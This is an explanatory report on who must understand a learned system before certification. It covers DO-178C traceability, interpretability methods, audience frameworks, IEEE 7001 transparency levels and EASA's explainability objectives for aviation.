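# Who Must Understand a Learned System Before It Is Certified: Explanation Requirements by Audience

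## Certification, neural networks and the need for explanation

Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or a body acting for it, that a system meets the rules for its intended use. Aircraft, trains and medical devices go through some form of it before they enter service. Much of the process depends on a reviewer being able to follow how a system works and why its makers think it is safe. This becomes hard when the system contains a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from instructions that a person wrote. A learned system is one with at least one such function. Regulators and researchers have responded with explanation requirements, under which particular people must understand a learned system, or one of its outputs, well enough to do their task.

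### Who has to prove what

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) adopts a general definition of certification as a third party's written statement that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. The organisation that asks for this statement, usually the manufacturer, is called the applicant and bears the burden of proof. For civil aircraft, the certification authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States.

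*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarises the European rules for aircraft systems as one requirement, that a system should safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. Nobody can check a flight computer directly against so general a requirement, so the authority also names means of compliance, which are methods it will accept for showing that a requirement is met. For aircraft software, the main one is the industry standard DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) recognises this standard as acceptable, but an applicant may propose another method if it gives an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it.

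The evidence an applicant must provide depends on how serious a software failure could be. A safety assessment assigns the software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for which the standard sets no objectives. The applicant must satisfy every objective for the software's level, submit certain records to EASA and provide the rest on request.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In European railways, an independent assessor examines the safety case before anyone considers approval (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*). DO-178C instead lists objectives and leaves most of the argument unstated. Holloway and Graydon (2018) wrote out the argument that the standard implies in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA project for the FAA. They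 found it difficult to discern the warrants, meaning the reasons why a given piece of evidence supports a given conclusion. This omission matters little while everyone builds software in the same way. It matters more when the technology changes, because engineers then have to work out why each objective was effective and whether it still is.

### How ordinary software explains itself

Suppose a system must sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not down. A programmer implements this requirement as one line that checks both conditions. A tester then tries three cases: low with the gear up (warning), low with the gear down (silence) and high with the gear up (silence). These cases show that each condition can change the result on its own, as DO-178C requires of tests at its highest level.

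Traceability is the record that ties these pieces together. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes the full chain for level A software, which runs from system requirements through high-level and low-level software requirements to source code, with test cases attached. It works in both directions:

- Forward, every requirement must lead to code that implements it and to tests that check it.
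- Backward, every piece of code must lead to a requirement. Code that leads to none is "extraneous" and counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

NASA says it keeps two-way tables of this kind in its own projects for much the same reason, so that developers build only what someone required and test all of it. The tables also let a reviewer with the documents find out why any line of code is there. Vidot and colleagues point out that nobody asks for "explainability" in conventional software because the requirements and traces already supply it.

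### Why trained weights break the chain

A camera system that finds the runway, an example Vidot and colleagues use, differs from the gear warning because no one can write down every way a runway may look through every sensor, in every weather and light. Developers instead collect images, perhaps millions, and rely on the data to complete the requirement. They must still describe the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the system should work, and show that the images represent it.

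Training produces a very long arithmetic expression. A single number in it, such as a weight of 0.37, cannot be traced to a particular requirement, because training adjusted all the weights together to reduce the error over the whole set of images. Removing that weight might spoil detection on wet runways at dusk, or it might have no noticeable effect. The code that multiplies and adds the weights is still fully traceable, and a handful of tests would execute all of it, but those tests would check almost nothing that the network learned in training.

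Losing the backward direction, from code to requirement, is arguably worse. Delseny and colleagues recall a well-known classifier for wolves and huskies that had learned to use the snow in the background. In conventional code, a reviewer would have flagged a line that tested for snow because no requirement called for it, but a network can apply the same rule without containing a line to flag.

A runway detector that finishes training before installation can return the same answer to the same image every time and still have no trace from its weights to a requirement. Vidot and colleagues and Delseny and colleagues consider only networks trained this way. Zietsman partly blames randomness for these problems, because identical inputs may give different outputs, but that applies to text generators that sample their answers.

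In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that the usual flow-down of requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour. Vidot and colleagues had expected the regulations to stay unchanged for networks trained before installation, and the gap to lie in the means of compliance. EASA has since proposed AI-specific rules as well. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had still not responded by September 2026 to public comments on the first proposal, from November 2025, and a second, for individual fields of aviation, is to follow.

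### Does the gap call for explanations?

It is not obvious that a neural network must be explained before it is certified, because certification already accepts parts that nobody examines in full. Delseny and colleagues give the example of commercial processors, which are so complex that engineers treat them partly as black boxes. Confidence in a processor comes from long and widespread service, a falling rate of newly reported faults and a strict definition of the instructions it accepts. Little of this carries over to a neural network that detects runways, because it does one job on comparatively few aircraft and its inputs are whatever the camera happens to capture.

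Mathematical proof is another candidate. Delseny and colleagues describe how a method called Reluplex proved properties of networks that issue collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft, such as never advising an unnecessary turn. No one had to understand the weights to do this, but the method handles only properties that an engineer can write as linear combinations of variables, which excludes properties like "this is a runway".

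*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of the certification literature which found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality, which would make explanation one contribution among several. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares explanation to structural inspection, which examines why a structure holds as well as how it performed under past loads. The same paper raises the objection that a perfect model would never fail and so would not need such inspection. This seems right but is of little use, because someone has to establish that the model is perfect, and Delseny and colleagues note that tests of a network with high-dimensional inputs cover only a tiny part of the inputs it could encounter.

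Pilots' representatives take a stricter position. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association as considering black-box systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, unsuitable for the aviation applications it was commenting on. Read strictly, this position would rule out many neural networks regardless of their test results. How strict it is depends on what "understand" means and who must understand the system.

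### What interpretability methods produce

An interpretability method is a technique that gives a human-readable account of what a model has learned or why it gave an output. The main families, applied to the runway detector, are these:

- A saliency map colours the parts of the image to which the output is most sensitive.
- Feature attribution gives each input, such as a pixel region or a sensor reading, a share of the credit for the output.
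- Local approximation fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour on slightly altered versions of one image.
- An example-based explanation shows training images that the network treats as similar to the present one.
- A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the image that would have led to a different answer.
- Analysis of internal features looks inside the network for patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as the painted stripes at the runway's end, and may suppress them to see what changes.

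Most of these are local explanations, which account for one output. A global explanation describes the behaviour of the whole model. The difference matters for certification because approval covers every flight the system will make. A hundred sensible-looking saliency maps explain only a hundred outputs, so drawing a conclusion about the ODD from them requires a further argument.

A model that is simple by design also differs from one that someone has to explain afterwards. A small decision tree sorts its inputs through a series of questions, and the questions that lead to an answer are its explanation. Delseny and colleagues observe that a tree also supplies the low-level requirements for its own software, which restores much of the lost chain. But a tree small enough to read would probably be poor at detecting runways. A system can also be hard to follow as a whole even when each part is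 readable. In the expert systems of the 1990s, specialists could inspect every rule, but there were so many rules, and their selection was so opaque, that users still couldn't follow a decision.

Adding an explanation afterwards introduces a new doubt, because the explanation may be wrong about the model. Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. As of 2021, Delseny and colleagues thought that concrete methods for producing evidence of an explanation's correctness were still lacking.

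Fidelity alone doesn't make an explanation useful. Vidot and colleagues draw on four published principles for explainable AI. One requires an explanation to represent how the algorithm reached its output, and another requires it to be meaningful to its audience. A printout of every weight would represent the algorithm completely but be almost meaningless to the people reading it.

### Five audiences and their decisions

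Vidot and colleagues name four parties in aviation who could need an explanation: the designer, the authorities, the pilot and the investigator. The list should also include the affected person, who bears the system's consequences without operating it. Standards bodies and researchers divide the roles in several other ways, but these five parties have clearly different decisions to make.

| Audience | Decision | A question about the runway detector |
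|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Whether to change the data, the training or the design | Why did it miss the runway in these forty images? |
| Authority | Whether to accept the applicant's evidence | What shows that it works throughout its ODD and does not rely on something irrelevant? |
| Operator (here the pilot) | Whether to follow the output now | Is that the runway, or should I abandon the landing? |
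| Investigator | What caused an event, and where it could happen again | What did the detector compute in the last thirty seconds? |
| Affected person (here a passenger) | Whether to accept an outcome or contest it | Did the system contribute to my injury, and whom can I hold to account? |

Different audiences can need conflicting things from an explanation. An engineer wants precise detail about how inputs relate to outputs, and has weeks to study it. A pilot who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system needs to know the situation, the reason for the handover and the available actions. Delseny and colleagues argue that explaining the model's internal logic at that moment is unnecessary and may even do harm, because it takes time to absorb. The certification authority may want to understand the model itself and also want proof that the pilot's explanation works for pilots.

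Researchers still often grade interpretability methods by a technical measure such as fidelity. Fidelity matters because an explanation that misdescribes the model could mislead any of the five audiences. But a faithful explanation may still reach the pilot too late, leave the investigator without a record, or mean nothing to the passenger. Because these audiences make such different decisions, a single technical score may not show whether an explanation is good enough for each of them.

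## How standards and researchers divide the audiences

One way to divide the people who need an explanation is into engineers, authorities, operators, investigators and affected people. Some researchers divide them by their role towards the system, and others by what they know. One standard names its own five groups and sets graded levels of transparency for each. The choice of groups matters in certification because nobody writes a requirement for a group that is missing from the list.

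### Six roles around a system

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, proposed that the useful question about a machine learning system is to whom it is interpretable. They distinguish six roles:

- Creators own or build the system.
- Operators give the system its inputs and receive its outputs.
- Executors make decisions that draw on those outputs.
- Decision-subjects bear the effects of the decisions.
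- Data-subjects are people whose personal data went into the training.
- Examiners test, audit or investigate the system.

An operator in this sense only handles inputs and outputs, which is a narrower job than a pilot's or a clinician's. At a lender, the employee who deals with customers is the operator, the senior staff who set the lending rules are the executors, and the applicant is the decision-subject. But one person can hold all three roles. A driver with a route-planning app types in a destination, picks one of the suggested routes and then drives it. A pilot using the runway detector is in much the same position, because the pilot reads the output, decides whether to land and is on board the aircraft.

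Roles can be hard to assign. Tomsett and colleagues debated who the executor is when a doctor uses a system that recommends treatments. The doctor decides on the options and is accountable to the medical authorities for them, but the patient makes the final choice.

They also distinguish explainability, which is how well a system can clarify the causes of its outputs, from transparency, which is how much it reveals about its internal workings and training data. Creators need both to improve the system. Executors mostly need explainability, while data-subjects who never see an output can only benefit from transparency. People's goals may also conflict, as when a loan applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score and the lender worries that an applicant who knows will game the system.

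For certification, the examiner is the least satisfactory of these roles because it covers both the authority and the accident investigator. Investigators consider outputs that a system has already produced, rather than the possible outputs that safety testers consider, so they need a record of the event, which an authority reviewing a new design does not need.

### Separating knowledge from needs

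In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that dividing people by role conflates what they know with what they need. The role of "model consumer", for instance, covers both a doctor and a patient, who probably need different explanations of the same output. Conversely, an auditor may want the same fine detail about input features as the model's creator, while knowing less about machine learning. They do not favour ranking people from novice to expert either, because such a scale ignores what people learn from experience.

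They describe three kinds of knowledge instead:

- Formal knowledge is theory, of the sort that textbooks contain.
- Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theory through tools, which people acquire by practice.
- Personal knowledge comes from someone's own experience and culture and is difficult to write down.

Each kind of knowledge can appear in three contexts: machine learning, the data domain (the subject the data describe) and the milieu (the physical and social surroundings in which people use the system). A captain might know the theory of instrument approaches, fly them every week and remember an airport where low sun hides the runway, yet know nothing about how a network learns. This captain is a novice on a scale of machine learning expertise, but an engineer looking for the detector's weak spots would benefit from asking about that airport.

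Suresh and colleagues sort needs into three layers. At the top are two long-term goals, which are to understand the model and to trust it. Below these come seven objectives that a person might pursue in the shorter term:

- debug or improve the model
- comply with standards or regulations
- decide how to act on an output
- justify an action that an output influenced
- find out how the system uses one's data
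- learn about the domain
- contest a decision.

The bottom layer has five tasks: assessing whether a particular prediction is reliable, detecting mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour, finding out what information the model uses, seeing how different factors influence its output, and learning its general strengths and limitations. One task can serve several objectives. For example, discovering that the runway detector has learned to rely on something irrelevant helps an engineer fix the detector, an authority judge compliance and an injured passenger's lawyer argue a case.

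To test the framework, Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers on interpretability systems or their users. They found people with instrumental knowledge of machine learning in 23 of the papers and people with personal knowledge of it in only two. They also cite interviews in which Bhatt and colleagues found that many organisations said they wanted to give users insight into their models, but that only the organisations' own developers used the interpretability methods.

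This framework is probably better than a list of roles for designing a study, because researchers can use it to decide what to ask about the participants. It's less suited to writing a rule, since an authority has to state who must receive what, and "the pilot" is easier to put in a regulation than "anyone with personal knowledge of the data domain". The objection is also weaker where a role guarantees some knowledge. A pilot's licence shows that its holder has certain formal and instrumental knowledge of flying, whereas no one can assume much about what a passenger or a patient knows.

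### The five groups in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, divides audiences by role. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). It covers both safety-critical systems and systems that use machine learning. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes the draft, gives the fullest public account of the reasoning behind the standard. Winfield chaired the working group, so this is an insider's account, although a fairly candid one.

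The standard names five groups that should benefit from transparency. Its groups and Tomsett and colleagues' roles correspond only roughly to the five audiences in certification:

| Audience | Role in Tomsett and colleagues | Group in IEEE 7001 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Creator | None |
| Authority | Examiner | Safety certification agencies |
| Operator | Operator, usually also executor | Users |
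| Investigator | Examiner | Incident and accident investigators |
| Affected person | Decision-subject | General public and bystanders |

The fifth group, lawyers and expert witnesses, may act for an affected person or the manufacturer. Engineers have no group because they apply the standard. Winfield and colleagues class users as non-experts, a label that fits pilots and clinicians poorly.

### What each level requires

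Every group has a transparency scale from 0 (none) to 5. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, levels 1 to 5 run from minimally acceptable to stringent. The working group wanted level 1 to be something a well-designed present-day system already has or could easily add, and some of the higher levels to need techniques that were still being researched.

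Users and certification agencies receive very different things. Winfield and colleagues do not number the most demanding requirements for agencies, which appear here in the last row:

| Level | Users | Certification agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A manual on how the system behaves in different circumstances (1); an interactive version or simulation (2) | A technical specification, and documents that show how the maker verified and validated the system |
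| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A high-level model of the system, such as a simulation |
| 4 and 5 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" (4); a continuous explanation that adapts to the user (5) | Source code and all the materials needed to repeat the verification and validation, including details of the training data |

The draft that Winfield and colleagues describe left level 5 for users undefined. This report takes its wording for that level from *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024). *Mind The Gap* used a draft from August 2021 and found no significant difference, for its purposes, between that draft and the published text.

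The users' scale mostly concerns how information is presented, while the agencies' scale concerns how much of the evidence they can access. An agency at the top of its scale can rerun the maker's tests and see whether it gets the same results. A user at the top of the users' scale has a more responsive explainer but cannot check it independently. For a learned system, the agency also receives details of the training data's contents and sources, which would help it judge whether the data represent the ODD. It would still have to work out for itself what the network had learned from the data.

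The scale for investigators is the most concrete. In the version for robots, each level includes those below it:

1. A device records the surroundings before and during an accident.
2. A log with dates and times records sensor inputs, user commands and the actions of the motors or other actuators.
3. The log follows an existing open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions.
4. The log records the reasons for those decisions.
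5. Investigators receive tools that help them to visualise the log.

Members of the public receive much less. At level 1 the system must identify itself as autonomous, and at higher levels it must give warnings and information about the data it collects. For lawyers and expert witnesses, the levels concern the company more than the product. Level 1 requires certified quality management, level 2 adds an ethical risk assessment, level 3 adds processes of ethical governance, and level 4 adds complete audit trails for all of these. An injured passenger would therefore learn little from the information required for the public, and would have to rely on a lawyer or expert to interpret the investigators' findings.

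### A worked assessment

The standard has two uses. A system transparency specification, written before or during a product's design, sets the levels the product should reach. A system transparency assessment determines which levels an existing product reaches. Winfield and colleagues illustrate both with fictional products.

They assess RoboTED, an internet-connected teddy bear with a chatbot, cameras for eyes and motorised limbs. An earlier ethical risk assessment had found, among other hazards, that children and parents might trust the toy too much and that without a log nobody could investigate an accident. The transparency assessment assumes that the maker has since added a data recorder. It then takes the groups in turn:

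- Users get levels 1 and 2. A manual for parents explains the risks of addiction, deception and over-trust and how to reduce them, and there is an interactive guide online.
- The public gets level 1, because the bear announces itself as a robot when it wakes.
- Certification agencies get level 2. The bear has a certificate under the European standard for electric toys, and the maker can supply descriptions of the system and its validation.
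- Investigators get level 2 because of the new recorder.
- Lawyers get level 2, since they can obtain the ethical risk assessment.

The example of a specification is for a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes, made by a fictional company, nextVac. The company asks for level 3 for agencies and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. It explains that investigators do not need a higher level, which would give the reasons for the robot's decisions, because the robot has few behaviours and will not learn. An applicant with a learned system would find this argument harder to make, and having to write it down seems a useful discipline.

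Neither exercise gives an overall pass mark. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a product "compliant" would be misleading. They say its maker should report the levels for every group. They expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels, but leave the choice to an ethical risk assessment. An authority using the standard for certification would have to set the minimum levels itself.

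### Information supplied or information understood

An assessor decides each level by checking whether the required property is "demonstrably present". For RoboTED, this means confirming that the manual exists and covers the right subjects. No parent has to read or understand it, so the levels certify only that somebody has supplied an explanation. Tomsett and colleagues had already distinguished in 2018 between an explanation, which a system provides, and an interpretation, which is the understanding a person gains from it.

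The standard's definition of transparency does require more than this. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder. A strict assessor could cite this definition to reject an unreadable manual. But Winfield and colleagues do not describe any user trial that would show whether a form is meaningful, and two assessors could easily disagree about it. Checking that the information is present takes less work and is more repeatable, which is presumably why the working group chose it.

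The word "honest" also requires fidelity. If a robot answers "why did you just do that?" with a plausible reason that had no part in its decision, the answer is not transparency under the definition. Yet a check for presence could still award level 3, because the function exists and produces an explanation. The investigators' scale has a similar problem at level 4. A conventional controller could log the rule that triggered an action, but a neural network has no such rule. Its recorder would probably have to store the output of an interpretability method, and the investigator would need other evidence that this output was faithful.

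Winfield and colleagues raise several of these doubts themselves. The working group discussed whether a plain log was enough or whether the system should also put events in context, which may introduce errors or bias because the system would be interpreting its own behaviour. They ask whether a deep neural network is transparent if someone can inspect all its parts but cannot understand the behaviour that emerges from them. They also cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. If that happened with a runway detector, a higher level of transparency for users could make them less likely to rely on the detector appropriately, and only testing real users' understanding would reveal the problem.

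This matters more for some groups than for others. An agency has months to ask further questions about documents it doesn't understand, and an investigator can call in specialists, but a pilot on final approach has only what the display shows.

### How designers received the levels

Schor and colleagues asked designers about the standard's levels for users, surveying 40 and then interviewing 22 of them. The standard's term "designers" also covers developers, product managers and others who build or buy such systems. Each interviewee considered one of the first three levels in one of two scenarios from the standard's appendices, about moderating videos or scoring loan applicants. Four thought the level was appropriate, eleven thought it was appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven thought it was not appropriate.

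Some of their reasons cast doubt on whether the levels are as testable as IEEE intends. One software engineer said he could not answer yes or no to whether he had provided "accessible information", as level 1 requires, because he had no information about who the users were or what they needed to know. Another interviewee thought that telling applicants why they had been refused a loan would only frustrate them unless they also learned what to do next. Suresh and colleagues make a similar point, that a person's role does not determine their needs. For example, two users of a loan system may need different explanations because one wants to understand a decision and the other wants to change it.

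The order of the levels is doubtful too. Higher levels should be harder to reach, but 16 of 32 survey respondents rated level 2 difficult to provide, compared with 11 of 31 for level 3 and 12 of 31 for level 4. The interactive training material required at level 2 may take more work than level 3's short message about the system's last action. Only levels 1 and 5 matched the standard's order. Level 1 was rated difficult by the fewest respondents (6 of 32) and level 5 by the most (26 of 32).

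These results come from a small group of designers, mostly at technology companies in Europe, none of whom gave aviation as a field of work. They reflect the designers' opinions and don't measure users' understanding. The study took place between September and December 2021, when the standard was still a draft, so it doesn't show how anyone has used the finished version.

Evidence that the standard has been used since publication is harder to find. IEEE lists it as active, but the working group's page showed no current projects in late 2025. IEEE intended it as an "umbrella" for more specific standards on autonomous vehicles, medical technology and other domains. Other working groups could still write these, and companies may be applying the levels privately. Published assessments of real safety-critical products would be far more informative than assessments of fictional toys and vacuum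 cleaners.

### Other standards, other lists

An applicant cannot assume that an audience named in one document will be named in another. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents, including the EU AI Act, European ethics guidelines and IEEE 7000, a standard on ethics in system design. Almost all included transparency requirements and treated explainability as part of transparency or closely related to it. But they differed considerably on which audiences should receive information and what it should contain, and many of the definitions were vague.

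The international standard ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is a more recent attempt to establish common terms. Its taxonomy of transparency defines the kinds of information that someone might disclose about an AI system and explains how each relates to the objectives of different stakeholders. This could help an applicant and an authority mean the same thing by a term such as "training data", but they would still need to agree on who must understand the system, and how well, before it enters service.

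## What European aviation guidance asks for

Issue 2 of EASA's AI Concept Paper, published in March 2024, sets out who must understand a learned system in aviation, and roughly how well, in 19 explainability objectives (EXP-01 to EXP-19). The paper is guidance, not law. Many objectives come with an "anticipated" means of compliance, a method that EASA expects to accept but has not formally adopted. EASA also warns that current technology may not be good enough to meet some objectives.

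### Two kinds of explainability

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. The objectives fall into two sets, according to who needs the information:

- Development and post-operations explainability (EXP-01 to EXP-09) is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators.
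- Operational explainability (EXP-10 to EXP-19) is for operators, whom EASA calls end users. Its examples are flight crew, air traffic controllers, control-room supervisors and maintenance engineers.

EASA groups engineers and investigators together because both want a very detailed view of the model, though they may work on the same system years apart. A developer looking for weak spots before approval and an investigator examining a crash both need to know where the model fails and which inputs cause it to fail. Maintenance engineers can belong to either set, since they may use a learned system to plan repairs and may also have to work out what an aircraft's own system did in flight.

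Both sets depend on learning assurance, the planned work by which an applicant shows that it has found and corrected errors in the training process and that the model performs well on data not used in training. Conventional development follows a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. For a learned system, the V becomes a W. The applicant collects data that match the ODD, trains and tests a model, then converts it to run on the aircraft's hardware and tests it again. EASA considers explanation impractical without the confidence this process gives. It also concedes that the process may leave the inside of a neural network opaque, which is why the first nine objectives exist.

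### Stakeholders, needs and methods

The applicant starts by listing everyone other than operators who needs explainability at any stage of the system's life (EXP-01). For each, it records a role, responsibilities and expected expertise, including any assumptions about training. It lists operators separately. For the runway detector, the first list might include the engineer who chose the images, the authority's software specialist and an investigator who knows flight recorders well but has never trained a network. Suresh and colleagues objected that a role alone does not show what a person knows, and recording expertise separately partly answers this.

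Next, the applicant states what each person needs (EXP-02). At a minimum, explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias remaining in the model, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. For a neural network, this support has to replace backward tracing.

Finally, the applicant identifies and documents the methods that will satisfy these needs (EXP-03). These methods may explain the whole model, a single output, or both. EASA does not prescribe a method, but it refers applicants to a survey from one of its research partnerships. It calls this material illustrative because most of it concerns networks that process images.

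### The methods EASA points to

That survey is in Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, which reports a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. The project ran from July 2020 to May 2021, so the survey predates the 2024 publication by years. The report's running example is a network that finds other aircraft in camera images.

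Three of the methods examine the model as a whole:

- Filter visualisation displays the weights of a network's filters as small pictures. It works for the first layer, whose filters have three channels like a colour photograph. Deeper layers are much harder to display. In AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, a single layer can have 384 filters with 256 channels each.
- Generative methods start from random noise and alter the image step by step to maximise g(x) − R(x). Here g(x) could be the network's score for "helicopter" in image x, and R(x) is a penalty that keeps the image looking natural.
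- Maximally activating inputs come from the same kind of search among real images. The engineer runs a whole dataset through the network and keeps the images with the highest g(x).

Cima and colleagues are lukewarm about all three. Noisy filters suggest that a network needs more training, but tidy filters don't show that it has had enough. A generated image might reveal that the network recognises helicopters by a brand logo. But the search that produces these images has many possible solutions, and researchers tend to publish the most readable ones. Cima and colleagues therefore treat filter pictures and generated images as sanity checks, which can uncover a fault but can't guarantee correct behaviour. They add that ordinary testing should already have caught any error that the real images reveal.

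The other methods explain single outputs. Local approximation looks for a simple model g that minimises

E(g) = L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the network, L measures how badly g imitates it in the neighbourhood π of the present image, and Ω measures how complicated g is. A formula with more terms may imitate the network better but is harder to read. This makes the trade-off between fidelity and simplicity explicit, although nothing in the expression represents a particular reader or task. Activation visualisation shows which parts of the network respond to an image. One simple saliency map comes from sliding a plain rectangle across the image and recording how far the network's confidence falls at each position.

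Saliency maps need particular care. Cima and colleagues cite tests in which some popular methods produced maps that did not depend on the model's trained weights. They advise setting the requirements before choosing a method, for instance that randomising the weights must change the map. Otherwise people may accept a map merely because it looks plausible.

In one of their own cases, the aircraft detector repeatedly mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. It had learned from pictures of a helicopter model whose rotor sits on a roughly triangular support, which resembles a cone. Comparing the network's internal activity for the cone with its activity for the training images could help an engineer see why the error kept recurring. A missed aircraft may be more dangerous than a false detection, but it is harder to explain because there is no detection to analyse. Cima and colleagues suggest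 using activation visualisation and saliency maps to investigate misses. For an image that contains no aircraft, they suggest showing where the network's confidence came closest to the detection threshold.

### Confidence, monitoring and recording

The remaining development objectives concern functions that the applicant builds into the system. The system must be able to indicate the level of confidence in an output, based on measurements or a calculation of uncertainty (EXP-04). It must also monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD (EXP-05), whether its outputs stay within the performance limits (EXP-06) and whether the confidence stays at the specified level (EXP-07).

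The ODD monitor has to check the distribution of inputs as well as their range. An approach at dusk might be well within the range of light levels the applicant tested the runway detector in. But an airline that made most of its approaches at dusk would still encounter a different mix of conditions from the one in the training images, and the detector's measured performance might no longer hold.

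The results of this monitoring go into the recorded data (EXP-08). The applicant must also provide the means to record and retrieve whatever is necessary to explain, after a flight, how the system behaved and how the operator interacted with it (EXP-09). Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself. EASA distinguishes three uses for the data:

- An airline, or another organisation that uses the system, checks that it is using the system safely.
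- The applicant looks for deviations from expected behaviour, such as inputs that drift away from the ODD assumed at approval.
- Official investigators reconstruct an accident or serious incident.

For investigators, the record must show the order of inputs and outputs, and any point at which communication or cooperation between the system and the operator broke down. This may require voice recordings or images of a controller's workstation. On an aircraft, the record must also be stored in memory that can survive a crash, which the other two uses do not need.

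None of the anticipated means of compliance explicitly requires logging the network's internal activity or the reasons for its outputs. IEEE 7001 does require logged reasons at level 4 of its scale for investigators. Under EASA's guidance, an applicant could probably record the inputs and outputs instead and keep the exact version of the network, so that specialists could later rerun it with any interpretability method they chose.

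When an applicant reuses or changes a model from an earlier project, EASA applies the monitoring and recording objectives (EXP-04 to EXP-09) again for every kind of change it lists. It applies EXP-01 and EXP-02 again for only one kind, and for the others the applicant may take credit for its previous work on those two objectives.

### What the operator should receive

EASA gives the example of a system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear. The crew should be told before the system lowers the gear, because lowering it changes the aircraft's performance, and they should be able to acknowledge the action or not. EASA uses the example only to illustrate timing, but it also helps illustrate the other operational objectives.

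The applicant first decides which of the system's outputs need an explanation (EXP-10). A command to lower the landing gear, for example, needs one. Each explanation must have the five attributes EASA lists: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity.

An understandable explanation is clear and unambiguous (EXP-11). The crew must perceive it correctly, understand it in the context of their task and be able to act on it. "Lowering gear in ten seconds" would probably meet this requirement, while a coloured chart of the network's inputs would not.

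A relevant explanation lets its receiver judge whether the decision is appropriate (EXP-12). EASA suggests six kinds of content that might help:

- the goal of the decision
- the assumptions and context of the system's training
- its usual way of reasoning, such as the steps it follows or the weight it gives to each factor
- the features of the situation that it took into account
- any trade-offs, for example between cost and risk
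- the sources of its data.

For the landing gear, the source of the height reading may be more useful to the pilots than an explanation of the network's reasoning, because they can check the reading against another instrument.

The level of abstraction, or amount of detail, should suit the task, the situation and the operator's expertise (EXP-13). A long explanation is of little use on final approach, but a very short one may confuse a novice. Where the system allows it, operators should be able to change the level of detail (EXP-14).

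EASA also lets the amount of detail depend on the operator's trust in the system, since an operator who trusts it may accept less explanation and one who doubts it may want more. This seems risky because an operator whose trust is misplaced would receive the least information that could correct it. Under a separate ethics objective, the system should carry no risk of creating over-reliance, so the applicant would have to reconcile the two.

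Timeliness covers when an explanation arrives (EXP-15) and whether the operator can ask for more (EXP-16). Before the flight, pilots can learn in training how the system works, which lets them interpret its actions themselves later. EASA calls this "latent explainability". During the flight, information with a short-term effect, such as the gear command, should generally come before the action, while information about longer-term strategy can accompany it. When time is critical, EASA sees no benefit in explaining in real time, and the explanation can wait until afterwards.

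The guidance addresses validity in a single sentence, which requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid (EXP-17). The last two objectives concern the monitors. Operators' training and instructions must include procedures for handling the monitors' results (EXP-18), and operators must learn of unsafe operating conditions early enough to take corrective action (EXP-19).

### Authority and criticality

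How much explanation an operator should receive depends mainly on how much authority the system has. EASA sorts systems into AI levels for this purpose:

| AI level | Who decides and acts | Example | Explanation for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The operator does both | Enhanced display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing interface requirements |
| 1B | The system proposes; the operator decides and acts | Assistant that suggests where to divert | Enough to judge the proposal |
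| 2A | The system may act under the operator's full oversight, with tasks divided in advance | Automatic set-up for landing | Enough to follow and oversee its actions |
| 2B | The two share a goal and can redistribute tasks as they go | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate and argue |
| 3A | The system does both; a remote operator can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to decide whether to override |
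| 3B | The system does both without an operator | Fully autonomous flight | None |

The gear-lowering system would probably be at level 2A. At level 1A, EASA relies on existing requirements. For the flight deck of a large aeroplane, CS 25.1302 sets a detailed certification requirement for designs that prevent crew errors and help crews manage them. For air traffic control, EASA says no current requirement covers human factors in equipment design, so a controller with a level 1A system has weaker protection than a pilot with one.

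Criticality is largely independent of the AI level, since a system that only displays information can still be safety-critical. EASA expects criticality to be the main influence on the development objectives. At first, EASA will not accept machine learning items at software level A or B in systems trained on labelled data, and it will accept them only at level D in systems trained on unlabelled data. It set these limits because there is little operational experience with the guidance and some objectives for the highest levels still lack a means of compliance.

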